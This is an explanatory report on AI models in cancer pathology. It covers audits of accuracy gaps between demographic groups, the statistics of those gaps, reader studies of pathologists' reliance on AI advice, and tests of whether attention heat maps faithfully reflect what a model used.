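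Lin and colleagues proposed three causes for the differences in accuracy. The first is that some groups supply fewer training slides. Because the models sometimes did worse in one group even when the numbers were similar, the team also proposed that some cancers are more common in certain groups, and that the models become better at diagnosing those cancers in those groups. The third is that a model may detect the effects of a mutation that often accompanies a cancer type and use them as a sign of that type, which works less well in groups where the mutation is rarer. This resembles the problem of confounded markers that Dawood and colleagues found.

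The team's remedy, FAIR-Path, adds a step to training based on contrastive learning. This method moves the embeddings of similar cases closer together and those of different cases further apart. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes FAIR-Path as a supervised form of it, in which known labels decide what counts as similar. Supervised contrastive learning generally works as follows, here with an invented lung cancer example:

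1. The network turns each slide in a small batch into an embedding. The software measures how similar any two embeddings are, on a scale from −1 to 1.
2. The software picks one slide as the anchor, for example an adenocarcinoma from a Black patient.
3. It pairs the anchor with another adenocarcinoma, this time from a white patient. This is the positive pair, which should be close together.
4. It also pairs the anchor with a squamous cell carcinoma from another Black patient. This is the negative pair, which should be far apart.
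5. It calculates a penalty from the two similarities, and training adjusts the network to reduce this penalty along with the usual one for wrong diagnoses.

With one pair of each kind, the penalty is:

penalty = −ln [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity of the positive pair, s₋ is that of the negative pair, and τ is a constant that the developers choose. If τ is 0.5 and the network has grouped the slides partly by race, s₊ might be 0.2 and s₋ might be 0.6, which gives a penalty of 1.17. If training changes the similarities to 0.8 and 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.22. With pairs chosen this way, any feature that reflects only race makes the negative pair more similar, which raises the penalty, so training discourages the network from using it.

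*Fairness-aware supervised hierarchical contrastive semantic learning for sexual dimorphism analysis*, which applies the method to gene activity, warns against treating each combination of disease and sex as a separate category, because the training would then push apart the data of men and women who have the same disease.

FAIR-Path reduced the gaps by about 88%, according to Caruso. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* gives the figure as "up to 88.5%", which would make it the best result rather than the typical one. Neither figure shows how the gaps narrowed. If a model is right for 95% of one group and 85% of another, raising the second figure to 94% cuts the gap by 90%. Changing the figures to 90% and 89% cuts it by the same amount but makes the model less accurate for the first group. A hospital therefore needs to see the accuracy for each group with and without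 FAIR-Path.

### Recovering sex, age and race from a slide

Models can often read a patient's demographics from a slide fairly easily, a task that Yu told Caruso is "thought of as a 'mission impossible'" for a pathologist. Chen, Verma and colleagues analysed 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026). They trained models to predict sex, age group (six bands) and self-reported race (five categories) in up to 25 organs, excluding organs such as the prostate and ovary from the sex predictions.

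| AUROC | Sex | Age group | Self-reported race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean across organs | 0.828 | 0.733 | 0.662 |
| Highest | 0.970 (stomach) | 0.882 (breast) | 0.793 (skin) |
| Lowest (pancreas) | 0.594 | 0.545 | 0.526 |

The figures for the pancreas may be low partly because it had only 814 patients, the fewest of any organ. The age figures may be slightly too high because the same person could appear in both training and test data. The effect is probably small, since most patients had only one case. The team avoided this overlap for sex and race by keeping each patient's samples together when it divided the data.

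Mount Sinai stains and scans its routine slides centrally, which makes hospital signatures a less likely explanation than in TCGA. Chen and colleagues checked two other explanations. The models might do well merely because some groups are larger, so the team retrained them with balanced groups. The mean AUROC fell by less than 0.01 for sex and age and by 0.018 for race. The models might also be recognising diseases that are more common in one group. For example, women aged 20 to 34 accounted for 30% of cases with diagnoses such as fibroadenoma, a benign breast lump, compared with 10% of all breast cases. When the team compared only patients with similar diagnoses, the mean AUROC fell by about 0.01 for sex and race and 0.02 for age.

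As a stricter control, the team trained the models on sets of patients who had similar diagnoses but belonged to different demographic groups. The mean AUROC for sex fell from 0.828 to 0.697. It was 0.702 when the team formed the sets without regard to diagnosis, so nearly all of the drop came from the new way of training. The drop is therefore weak evidence that diagnosis explains much of the original AUROC.

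Some of the remaining signal may come from real differences in tissue, such as skin pigment or the shrinking of the breast's glandular tissue with age. Some may also come from differences in medical care. For example, doctors may biopsy a rash more readily in some groups than in others, so the slides would show a different mix of disease. The study did not identify which features the models used.

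Chen and colleagues stress that a diagnostic model does not necessarily use a patient's race, even if its embeddings contain that information. As with hospital signatures, using race helps the model only if race was associated with the diagnosis in the training data. In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, embeddings of pathology report text contained information about race, but removing the dimensions most closely linked to it barely changed the model's accuracy or fairness. This result is only suggestive, because the information was spread thinly over many dimensions and some of it must have remained.

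The same caution applies to Yu's view that the models in the Harvard audit relied on demographic patterns. A gap in accuracy does not prove this, even when race can be predicted from the slides. FAIR-Path provides better evidence, because training that played down demographic differences also shrank the gaps. However, the same training also separates the cancer types more clearly, which alone could improve accuracy for the groups with the worst results.

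### Poor ranking and shared thresholds

A gap in accuracy between patient groups can take two forms, which call for different remedies. The model may be worse at ranking diseased patients above healthy ones in one group, or it may rank patients equally well in both groups but give one group higher scores overall. In an invented example, scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the model classifies a patient as positive at a score of 1 or more.

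| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score without disease | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean score with disease | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| False positives | 16% | 31% | 16% |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 93% | 50% |

Groups A and B have the same AUROC because every score in B is 0.5 higher than in A. At the shared threshold, B has almost twice as many false alarms but fewer missed cancers, so neither group is clearly better off. A threshold of 1.5 for B would give both groups the same results.

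No threshold can do that for group C. Lowering the threshold to 0 raises the sensitivity to 84%, but half of the people without the disease then get a false alarm. The model has to improve, or doctors need another test for these patients.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, compared accuracy between patient groups for 133 models that read chest X-rays, skin images or retinal scans. Most of the evidence comes from 117 chest X-ray models, each with one threshold for all patients. No model had a statistically significant race gap in AUROC at either of the two US hospitals that had recorded race, but the gap in false positives was significant for 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. In the typical model, the racial group with the most false positives had 12 more per 100 X-rays without the finding than the group with the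 fewest at the first hospital, and 6 more at the second.

The pattern often resembled that of groups A and B. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model wrongly flagged 13 of every 100 X-rays without the finding from Hispanic patients and 28 of every 100 from white patients. But it detected only 50 of every 100 real findings in Hispanic patients, compared with 70 of every 100 in white patients. Comparing false alarms alone would suggest that the model worked better for Hispanic patients, even though it missed more of their findings.

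When data from the two hospitals were combined, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUROC, although none did at either hospital separately. The mix of hospitals differed between race groups, so the combined figures partly compared one hospital with the other. The 16% glioma gap may also partly reflect differences between hospitals.

These results do not show that the models rank patients equally well in every group. At the first hospital, a gap in AUROC had to exceed about 0.08 for the typical model to count as significant, so the tests could easily have missed a smaller one. Age was an exception, with 64 of the models showing a significant gap in AUROC between age groups within hospitals. Nobody has repeated the comparison on this scale with pathology slides.

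When Lotfinia and colleagues trained some encoders on equal numbers of X-rays from each race group, the threshold problem remained, and the gap in false positives was about as large as with the ordinary mix. They suggest checking the threshold before retraining a model, though they did not test whether separate thresholds work.

Thresholds by race would also be awkward to apply. Mount Sinai, for example, had no usable record of race for 19% of its patients. Setting thresholds by how the image was made may be enough. Lotfinia and colleagues cite an X-ray study by Lotter in which using a separate threshold for each X-ray view reduced the largest race gap in sensitivity from 7.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The closest equivalent in pathology would be a separate threshold for each scanner or type of specimen, though this would help only if the scanners or specimen types differed between the groups.

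### Gaps produced by chance

Even a perfectly fair model will show a gap, because every measured accuracy contains some random error. Suppose its true sensitivity is 80% in two groups, one with 200 cancers in the test set and the other with 15. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.8 × 0.2/15) = 0.107

The measured sensitivities will then differ by 8 or 9 percentage points on average, and in about one test in 20 by more than 21 points. With three or more groups, the gap between the highest and lowest tends to be even larger.

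Lotfinia and colleagues applied this reasoning to the sensitivity gaps published by Vaidya and colleagues. They assumed that the true sensitivity was the same in every race group, simulated 2,000 sets of results with the published group sizes, and checked how often chance alone produced a gap as large as the published one. Each gap below is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest sensitivity among three race groups.

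| Type of tumour | Patients in smallest group | Published gap | Average gap from chance | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ductal breast cancer | 69 | 5.7 | 5.3 | No |
| Lobular breast cancer | 55 | 17.5 | 5.8 | Yes |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 100 | 7.9 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Squamous lung cancer | 26 | 7.3 | 8.7 | No |
| Glioma without IDH1 mutation | 9 | 11.0 | 12.5 | No |
| Glioma with IDH1 mutation | 15 | 29.5 | 12.8 | Yes |

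The two lung cancer gaps are nearly the same size, but only the one based on larger groups is statistically significant. In the smallest glioma group, one patient changes the sensitivity by 11 percentage points, which equals the entire published gap. A non-significant result doesn't show that the model is fair, because a test on nine patients would detect only a very large gap.

This analysis did not cover the AUROC gaps that made the audit well known. A rough calculation suggests that the reported gap for glioma is imprecise. If a group has 15 patients with the mutation and 9 without, and the model's true AUROC is 0.85, the standard error is about 0.08. The measured AUROC could then be off by 0.15 in either direction, which is almost as large as the reported gap.

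Counting several images from one patient as independent makes the problem worse. To test this, Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among their chest X-ray patients, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. When they treated images as independent, 52% of the tests for a gap in false positives were significant at the 5% level. When they resampled whole patients, the share was 5%, as expected by chance. Audits of pathology models also need to resample whole patients, since one patient often has many slides.

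### EGFR predictions by genetic ancestry

*Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* (Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence of a ranking gap in pathology. The researchers tested two models that predict EGFR mutations in lung adenocarcinoma. They used DNA, not self-reported race, to determine the ancestry of 1,759 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. The table shows the results of the better model, which OncoDaily's *A Great Validation of the Power of Fine-Tuning Pathology Foundation Models* identifies as EAGLE.

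| Ancestry | Patients | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 1,465 | 0.84 | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| African | 54 | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Asian | 95 | 0.68 | 0.55 to 0.78 |

The intervals for European and Asian ancestry do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The African group is too small to show whether the model works equally well for them. Specimen type could explain part of the lower AUROC in Asian patients. The AUROC was 0.66 on samples from the pleura, the lining around the lung, compared with 0.86 on samples from the lung. If a larger share of the Asian patients had pleural samples, that alone would lower their AUROC.

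The gap matters because EGFR mutations are especially common in Asian patients with lung cancer. Rakaee and colleagues calculated that the model could replace 57% of rapid EGFR tests while detecting 84% of the mutations. Those figures cover all patients, and the sensitivity among Asian patients could be much lower. A new threshold would not solve this, because the model ranks these patients poorly, as in group C. Chad Vanderbilt, one of EAGLE's developers, has suggested fine-tuning it on a broader group of patients, according to OncoDaily.

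### Marketed products

All of these audits tested research or open-source models. Few published audits seem to compare the accuracy of marketed slide-reading products by race or ancestry. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a review of 27 studies, lists chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, eye images and health records among the uses it covers, but not pathology slides. Many of the pathology products that Matthews and colleagues examined have no published study to audit.

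Wang and Odabachian recommend that developers report accuracy for each relevant demographic and clinical group. Chen and colleagues ask for at least a clear account of who was in the study. Faisal Mahmood, who led the 2024 audit, wants regulators to require results by demographic group before they approve a product.

A hospital buying a tool could ask the manufacturer for the following figures in each group: the AUROC, the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital will use, and the number of patients with and without the disease. The hospital could rarely produce these figures itself, because an audit needs about 430 patients with cancer in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 90%. For smaller groups, several hospitals would each have to compare the groups among their own patients and then combine the results.

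## Experiments on pathologists reading with AI advice

The tests described so far score a model on its own, but most tissue tools only advise a pathologist, who may ignore a correct alert or accept a false one. In reader studies, which measure the effect of this advice, the same pathologists judge the same slides with and without AI, and researchers compare both sets of answers with a reference standard. In a fully crossed study, every pathologist reads every case both ways. *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment* (Nagpal, Foote and colleagues, 2020) describes a fully crossed study of prostate grading.

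Researchers usually leave two to four weeks between the readings with and without AI, because a pathologist who remembers a slide could repeat the earlier answer. They may also have half the readers start with AI and half without, because people tend to improve with practice. Some studies of second-read tools omit the gap on purpose and show the output as soon as the pathologist has recorded a diagnosis. This matches how the tool would be used, but it makes the effect of the AI harder to separate from the effect of looking twice.

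### Gains in detecting and grading cancer

Paige Prostate, also called Paige Prostate Detect, was the first AI system in pathology to receive FDA authorisation. Raciti, Sue and colleagues (2023) report its pivotal trial in *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains*. Sixteen pathologists read 610 prostate slides, first alone and immediately afterwards with Paige's output. Their average sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6% and their specificity from 97.3% to 98.0%. Of the 9,760 pairs of readings, 341 went from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong.

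The pathologists could also defer a slide, for example to order an extra stain, and Raciti and colleagues counted every deferral as correct. The FDA counted deferrals as positive results and used only 527 of the slides, so that no patient appeared twice. Its decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, gives a similar rise in sensitivity, from 89.5% to 96.8%. Specificity was much lower than in Raciti and colleagues' analysis, and the difference between 88.4% without Paige and 89.5% with it was not statistically significant.

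Most of the gain in sensitivity came from deferrals. On average, a pathologist working alone called 18 of the 171 cancer slides benign. With Paige, the pathologist changed about 13 of those answers, about three to a diagnosis of cancer and the rest to requests for more information. The gain also varied between pathologists. Two general pathologists with unaided sensitivities of 73% and 75% improved by 24 and 19 percentage points, while one prostate specialist improved by 0.6. Without those two generalists, the average gain would have been 5.3 points instead of 7.3.

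The FDA expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower" than 7.3%, because each man has many biopsy cores taken, often with cancer in several, and because pathologists normally order more tests when in doubt. Paige funded the trial and employed most of the researchers.

Ibex's Galen Second Read, which the FDA cleared in January 2025, had a less favourable result. Twelve pathologists took part, and each of the 772 slides was read by three of them, with and without the software, two weeks apart. According to the summary that Innolitics reproduces, sensitivity rose from 90.5% to 93.9%, but specificity fell from 91.1% to 87.9%. The software only flags slides that a pathologist has called benign, so it can lead the pathologist to find a missed cancer or raise a false alarm, but it can't correct a false alarm already raised.

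With Galen, the pathologists corrected 41 of 113 misses and wrongly changed 36 of 1,027 correct benign readings. The two counts are similar, but about half of the slides in the study were positive. If only 1% of the slides that pathologists called benign contained cancer, the same rates would produce 36 corrections and about 350 new false positives per 10,000 such slides. An extra stain would probably reverse many of the false positives.

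Pathologists also responded very differently to the alerts. Two had each missed nine positive slides. One corrected a single miss and kept all of their correct benign readings. The other corrected eight, but also changed 11 of 86 correct benign readings to false positives. A laboratory can't predict the effect of such a tool from the software's accuracy alone.

AI has also helped with grading. In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, 14 readers graded 160 biopsies, and their agreement with experts (quadratic-weighted kappa) rose from 0.799 to 0.872 with AI assistance. On 87 biopsies from elsewhere, it rose from 0.733 to 0.786. As a group, the assisted readers also did better than the AI alone, so they must have rejected at least some of its mistakes.

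AI advice has less room to improve accuracy when pathologists are already accurate. Eloy, Marques and colleagues (2023) gave four pathologists 105 prostate biopsies to read, first alone and then with Paige Prostate. Their accuracy was 95% unaided and stayed about the same with the AI. The benefit was in efficiency, as the title *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Cancer Diagnosis Improves the Efficiency of Pathologists in Prostatic Biopsies* indicates.

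The experiment with the most readers was an online study by Meyer, Khademi and colleagues, *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions* (2022), in which 116 pathologists and students graded 12 prostate biopsies. They graded 87% correctly without AI and 92% with it. How much they relied on the advice depended on how useful they believed AI to be in general, not on their opinion of this tool. However, the team recruited through an open Facebook group and did not verify anyone's credentials, as CAP Today points out.

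### Cancers missed alongside the model

AI advice can improve pathologists' average accuracy while also causing new errors. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*. Eight French pathologists read 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without AI, at least two weeks apart and in random order. They classified each biopsy as normal tissue, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (precancerous change), or invasive carcinoma. No stain can determine which of these categories is correct. With AI, the pathologists agreed with one another more often, and their sensitivity for carcinoma rose from 83% to 89%.

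The model missed six of the 39 carcinomas. When the pathologists read those six slides with its advice, they found the carcinoma in 29 of 48 readings (60%), compared with 94% of readings in which the model was right. The advice may not have caused the whole difference, because the six slides were difficult, with crushed tissue, awkward cutting angles or tumour beneath a normal surface. Only five of the 19 misses seem to have been by a pathologist who found that carcinoma when working alone. Those five are the best evidence that the AI caused harm, though some pathologists also change their minds between two unaided readings.

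Less experienced pathologists made the more serious errors, accepting the model's answer of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue for carcinomas. Two head and neck specialists also missed carcinomas but called them high-grade dysplasia. The model made the opposite mistake with three high-grade dysplasias, labelling them carcinoma, but the pathologists corrected all three.

### Estimates of tumour cell percentage

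*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to measure automation bias. Participants estimated the tumour cell percentage, the share of cells in a sample that are cancerous. Laboratories need this figure before genetic tests, because a test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage. This threshold is the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing.

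The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. They estimated the percentage on 20 image patches of breast and bowel cancer, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI prediction. In each round, half of the patches had a ten-second countdown. The predictions came from a real model, which was accurate on about half of the patches and often far from the correct value on the rest. The table gives errors in percentage points.

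| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned judgements | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI's advice made participants' estimates more accurate on average. But participants followed the advice across the 25% threshold 67 times, moving from the right side to the wrong side in 38 cases and correcting a mistake in the other 29. A smaller average error therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions at a threshold.

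The study's automation bias rate of about 7% is 38 cases of the error divided by all 560 estimates made with AI, so it is not the chance that a pathologist will give in to wrong advice. Many of the 560 estimates gave no opportunity for this error, because the advice was right or the participant had already been wrong. Rosbach and colleagues do not report how many opportunities there were. If, for example, the AI was on the wrong side of 25% in 140 cases and the participants had been right alone in 110 of them, wrong advice would have overturned 35% of the correct judgements it contradicted. The 7% figure also appears in an earlier paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), but that paper describes the same experiment and is not a replication.

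Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without any advice. Tumour cell percentage is hard to judge by eye, and someone who answers 28% one week could easily answer 22% two weeks later. Nobody repeated the round without AI, so the experiment can't show how many reversals were ordinary variation. Because everyone did the unaided round first, any improvement from practice would also have looked like a benefit of the AI.

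The overturned judgements were no more frequent with the countdown, but the errors were about 8 points larger. That difference is based on 19 cases in each condition and has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so chance could explain it. A test across all the estimates gives firmer evidence that participants moved closer to the AI's answer when they were short of time.

### How much weight advice deserves

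Psychologists measure the influence of advice on a numerical estimate with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees an AI prediction of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is (50 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. A negative weight means they moved away from it.

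Giving advice some weight is rational, because two imperfect estimates often err in different directions and averaging them cancels part of the error. If the errors are independent and neither source is consistently too high or too low, the best weight is:

best weight = r² / (r² + a²)

Here r is the reader's typical (root-mean-square) error and a is the AI's. In the invented examples below, r is 15 percentage points.

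| AI's typical error | Best weight | Combined error at best weight | Combined error at a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 13.4 | 16.8 |

A reader who always gives the AI's estimate the same weight as their own does well in the first two rows but does worse than they would alone in the third. Readers rely too much on advice when they give it more weight than its accuracy justifies, especially if they keep doing so after it has become unreliable. The formula also assumes that the AI and the reader don't make the same mistakes. If overstained tissue misleads both, their agreement is falsely reassuring.

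Rosbach and colleagues found that participants' final estimates were predicted by about 0.55 times their own first estimate plus 0.44 times the AI's. With the countdown, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. People usually give outside advice a weight of about 0.3, according to research the team cites. A weight of about 0.5 would be rational for sound, independent advice. The participants therefore gave the AI's advice more weight than people usually give advice, though not obviously too much.

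They also distinguished good advice from bad to some extent, giving the AI's prediction a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. Advice that is further from the truth can still improve an estimate at a weight of 0.30. If the true value is 30%, the first estimate 25% and the advice 40%, the result is 29.5%. But if the true value is 20%, the first estimate 22% and the advice 50%, the same weight gives about 30%, and the sample wrongly appears to have enough tumour cells for sequencing.

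All of these weights probably overstate the AI's influence somewhat. A more accurate second estimate would be closer to a good AI prediction even if the person had never seen it. The measure the team used to compare people also ignores the direction of a change. Someone who moves from 40% to 30% after advice of 60% scores 0.25, as if they had partly followed the advice, although the ordinary weight of advice is −0.5.

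On that measure, which runs from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience. People with more than 15 years in the field would therefore score 0.18 lower than those with less than five, but only two participants were in that second group. Reliance was also slightly lower on patches where people had felt sure of their unaided estimate, and higher where they felt sure of their estimate with AI. An experienced pathologist who discounts all advice will also reject advice that would have corrected a mistake, so low reliance isn't always good.

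### Planted errors and trainees

*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026), a study of a prostate model, calls automation bias in pathology "incompletely characterised". One reason is that the larynx and tumour cell experiments relied on mistakes their models happened to make. Models tend to fail on images that pathologists also find difficult, so it is hard to separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of a hard case. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately giving wrong advice on cases that pathologists would normally get right.

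The clearest experiment of this kind comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, reports that Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
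|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are much larger than any in the pathology studies. But the radiologists were choosing among categories of suspicion that can be close together, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital should accept. The study also compared good advice with bad, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without advice. It does suggest that experience protects only partly against bad advice, as the larynx study also found.

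Trainees may be especially vulnerable to wrong AI advice, though again the better evidence comes from outside pathology. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points both among students and among all participants. Wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students.

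*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments in which participants classified tissue samples with a biased AI, and concludes that warnings made them less likely to adopt its bias. The images, diseases and AI were all invented so that prior knowledge would not matter. The result may not apply to pathologists, who have years of training and may already know that the software makes mistakes.

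### Loss of skill

Pathologists who rely on AI for long enough might become worse at working without it. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, a 2026 review of cancer that grows along nerves, argues that if AI takes over routine screening for this feature, pathologists may lose the ability to spot subtle cases and therefore to catch the AI's errors. This is plausible, but the review presents it as a risk, not a measured effect.

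None of the reader studies above measured loss of skill, and they could not have done so because each included only one short period of AI use. A proper test would measure pathologists' unaided accuracy before and after months of work with AI, and compare the change with that of colleagues who had worked without it. Trainees would need a separate test, because they might fail to acquire the skill at all.

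### Differences from ordinary work

Most of these experiments had 4 to 28 readers, often volunteers or people from the researchers' own networks. Pathologists respond to AI so differently that one or two unusual readers can shift the result, as the Paige trial shows, and adding slides does not solve this problem.

The tasks were also simpler than a real diagnosis. Rosbach and colleagues used small patches, so participants did not have to search a whole slide for the relevant area. Pathologists in the Paige trial saw one slide at a time, without the patient's history or other cores. Per-slide results also understate how often a patient gets a false alert, because each patient can have several slides. When Ibex tested Galen on its own on men whose biopsies had originally been reported as benign, its specificity was 91.6% per slide but 46.9% per patient.

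Nearly a third of the slides in the Paige trial were positive, and about 89% of the software's alerts were right. In a laboratory where 5% of slides show cancer, about half of the alerts would be right. The trial can't show how pathologists would respond to alerts that are wrong that often.

Finally, no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that their participants may have been less diligent than at work, which would make them more likely to accept wrong advice. Knowing that researchers would score every answer could instead have made them more careful. The participants also used the AI for only 20 patches, whereas a hospital pathologist may use the same tool for months and learn where it tends to fail, or stop checking it because it is usually right.

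## Explanations and trust: tests of heat maps, surveys and interviews

Pathologists could judge AI advice better if they knew what it was based on, so developers often supply an explanation with the result. *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* (2025) lists heat maps laid over the slide, a panel of the highest-ranked tiles, cell counts and indicators of the model's confidence. Other systems retrieve similar past cases or generate a written rationale.

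All of these explanations can mislead. A confidence score is not the chance that the model is right. The similar cases a tool retrieves are usually the slides with the nearest embeddings, so an encoder with a strong hospital signature may retrieve slides from the same hospital rather than ones with the same diagnosis. A language model can write a convincing sentence about irregular nuclei even if the nuclei had no effect on the score. Researchers have tested heat maps the most.

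Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, distinguish two qualities that an explanation needs. An explanation has causal validity if changing the highlighted tissue changes the model's output, and causability if it helps a pathologist form a clinically meaningful understanding of the result. It can have one without the other. For example, if a model relies on pen marks, a heat map that highlights the tumour would look better than one that highlights the pen marks, but it would misrepresent how the model reached its result.

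### How an attention map is made

The attention weights introduced earlier start as raw scores. A small network gives each tile a raw score, e, and the software turns these scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / [exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ)]

The map shows these weights as colours. An invented example, with a slide of five tiles and a model whose last step is linear, shows what the colours leave out. Each tile then also has an evidence value, which is the log-odds of cancer that the model would give for that tile alone. The log-odds for the slide is the weighted average of these values.

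| Tile | Raw score | Weight | Evidence for cancer | Weight × evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Tumour gland | 1.5 | 0.27 | +6 | +1.62 |
| Inflamed tissue | 1.0 | 0.16 | −1 | −0.16 |
| Normal gland | 0 | 0.06 | −2 | −0.12 |
| Muscle | 0 | 0.06 | −1 | −0.06 |

The last column adds up to 1.28, which corresponds to a 78% probability of cancer. The fat is brightest on the map, but removing it and recalculating the weights raises the probability to 91%, because the fat was only diluting the evidence from the tumour. Removing the tumour gland lowers the probability to 38%, which makes the slide negative at a threshold of 50%. The positive result therefore depended on the tumour, although its weight was little more than half that of the fat.

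Similar problems occur on real slides. *Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification* (2023) shows normal slides where a standard attention model concentrated on particular tissues, such as fat. On tumour slides, the same model tended to highlight only part of the tumour. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) reports strong false hot spots on slides without tumour.

The colour scale can add to the problem. A common method subtracts the lowest weight on the slide from each tile's weight and divides by the range, so the tile with the highest weight always gets the brightest colour. On a benign slide with 2,000 tiles, the weights might range only from 0.0004 to 0.0006, but the map would still go from the darkest colour to the brightest.

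Even an accurate heat map shows only where the evidence lies, not which feature of the tissue mattered, as *SCALE* (2026) points out. A bright patch over a tumour looks the same whether the model responded to the nuclei or to an unusually dark stain. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) add in *Symb-xMIL* that heat maps don't explain how a model combines evidence from different regions.

### Tests that remove tissue

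A heat map is faithful if it reflects what the model used. Researchers can test this by removing tissue from the input and measuring the change in output. One older approach covers part of the slide with grey squares, but Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2024) explain in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* that such squares do not appear in training data and can make a model's output erratic. Models that treat a slide as a bag of tiles allow a cleaner test because they accept any number of tiles, so researchers can leave some out.

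Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, ran this test as follows:

1. They ranked a slide's tiles by their values on the heat map and divided them into 100 groups.
2. They removed the groups one at a time, starting with the highest values, and recorded the model's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly.
3. They started again with the full slide and removed the groups with the lowest values first. The output should now hold up for longer.
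4. They plotted both sets of outputs and calculated the area between the two curves.

A larger area means a more faithful map, and a random ranking gives an area of about zero. The team compared six ways of making maps across 60 combinations of ten datasets, two foundation models and three designs for merging the tiles. On every slide, they ranked the six methods and a random map from 1 (best) to 7 (worst).

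The best method on average, with a mean rank of 1.8, was to give the model one tile at a time and record its output. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network, came next at 2.1, followed by integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each tile, at 2.8. Attention maps and two cruder gradient methods had mean ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. In several settings, attention maps were hardly more faithful than random ones.

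Attention maps were more competitive in classification, the task closest to cancer detection, than in predicting survival or a continuous score. The benchmark is therefore weaker evidence against using them in a cancer detector than in a prognostic tool. It also used research models, so a hospital would have to ask the manufacturer how its product makes its maps and whether anyone has tested them in this way.

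Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, tested whether the tiles with the highest attention were sufficient and necessary for a model's result, using nine datasets and nine model designs. When the models were given only those tiles, the F1 score, averaged over the diagnostic classes, fell by 0.078, so the tiles were not sufficient. When the models were given all the other tiles instead, the score changed by only 0.033, so the high-attention tiles were hardly necessary either.

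The second result does not always indicate a fault. If a tumour covers half the slide, a model can still detect cancer in the remaining tiles after losing the ones it weighted most. Li and Su found that in 73% of a set of breast slides, at least two separate groups of up to eight tiles could each support the model's decision alone. A pathologist who looks only at the brightest region could therefore overlook a second area of disease that the model would also have recognised.

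A heat map that locates a tumour much better than another map may be only slightly better at showing what the model used. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) introduces a mapping method and tests it on 45 lymph node slides. Its maps ranked tumour tiles above other tiles with an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.625 for a method that covers regions one by one. A second test, on 40 slides, measured how fast the model's output fell as tissue was removed. The new method's lead on this test was statistically significant but only 0.033.

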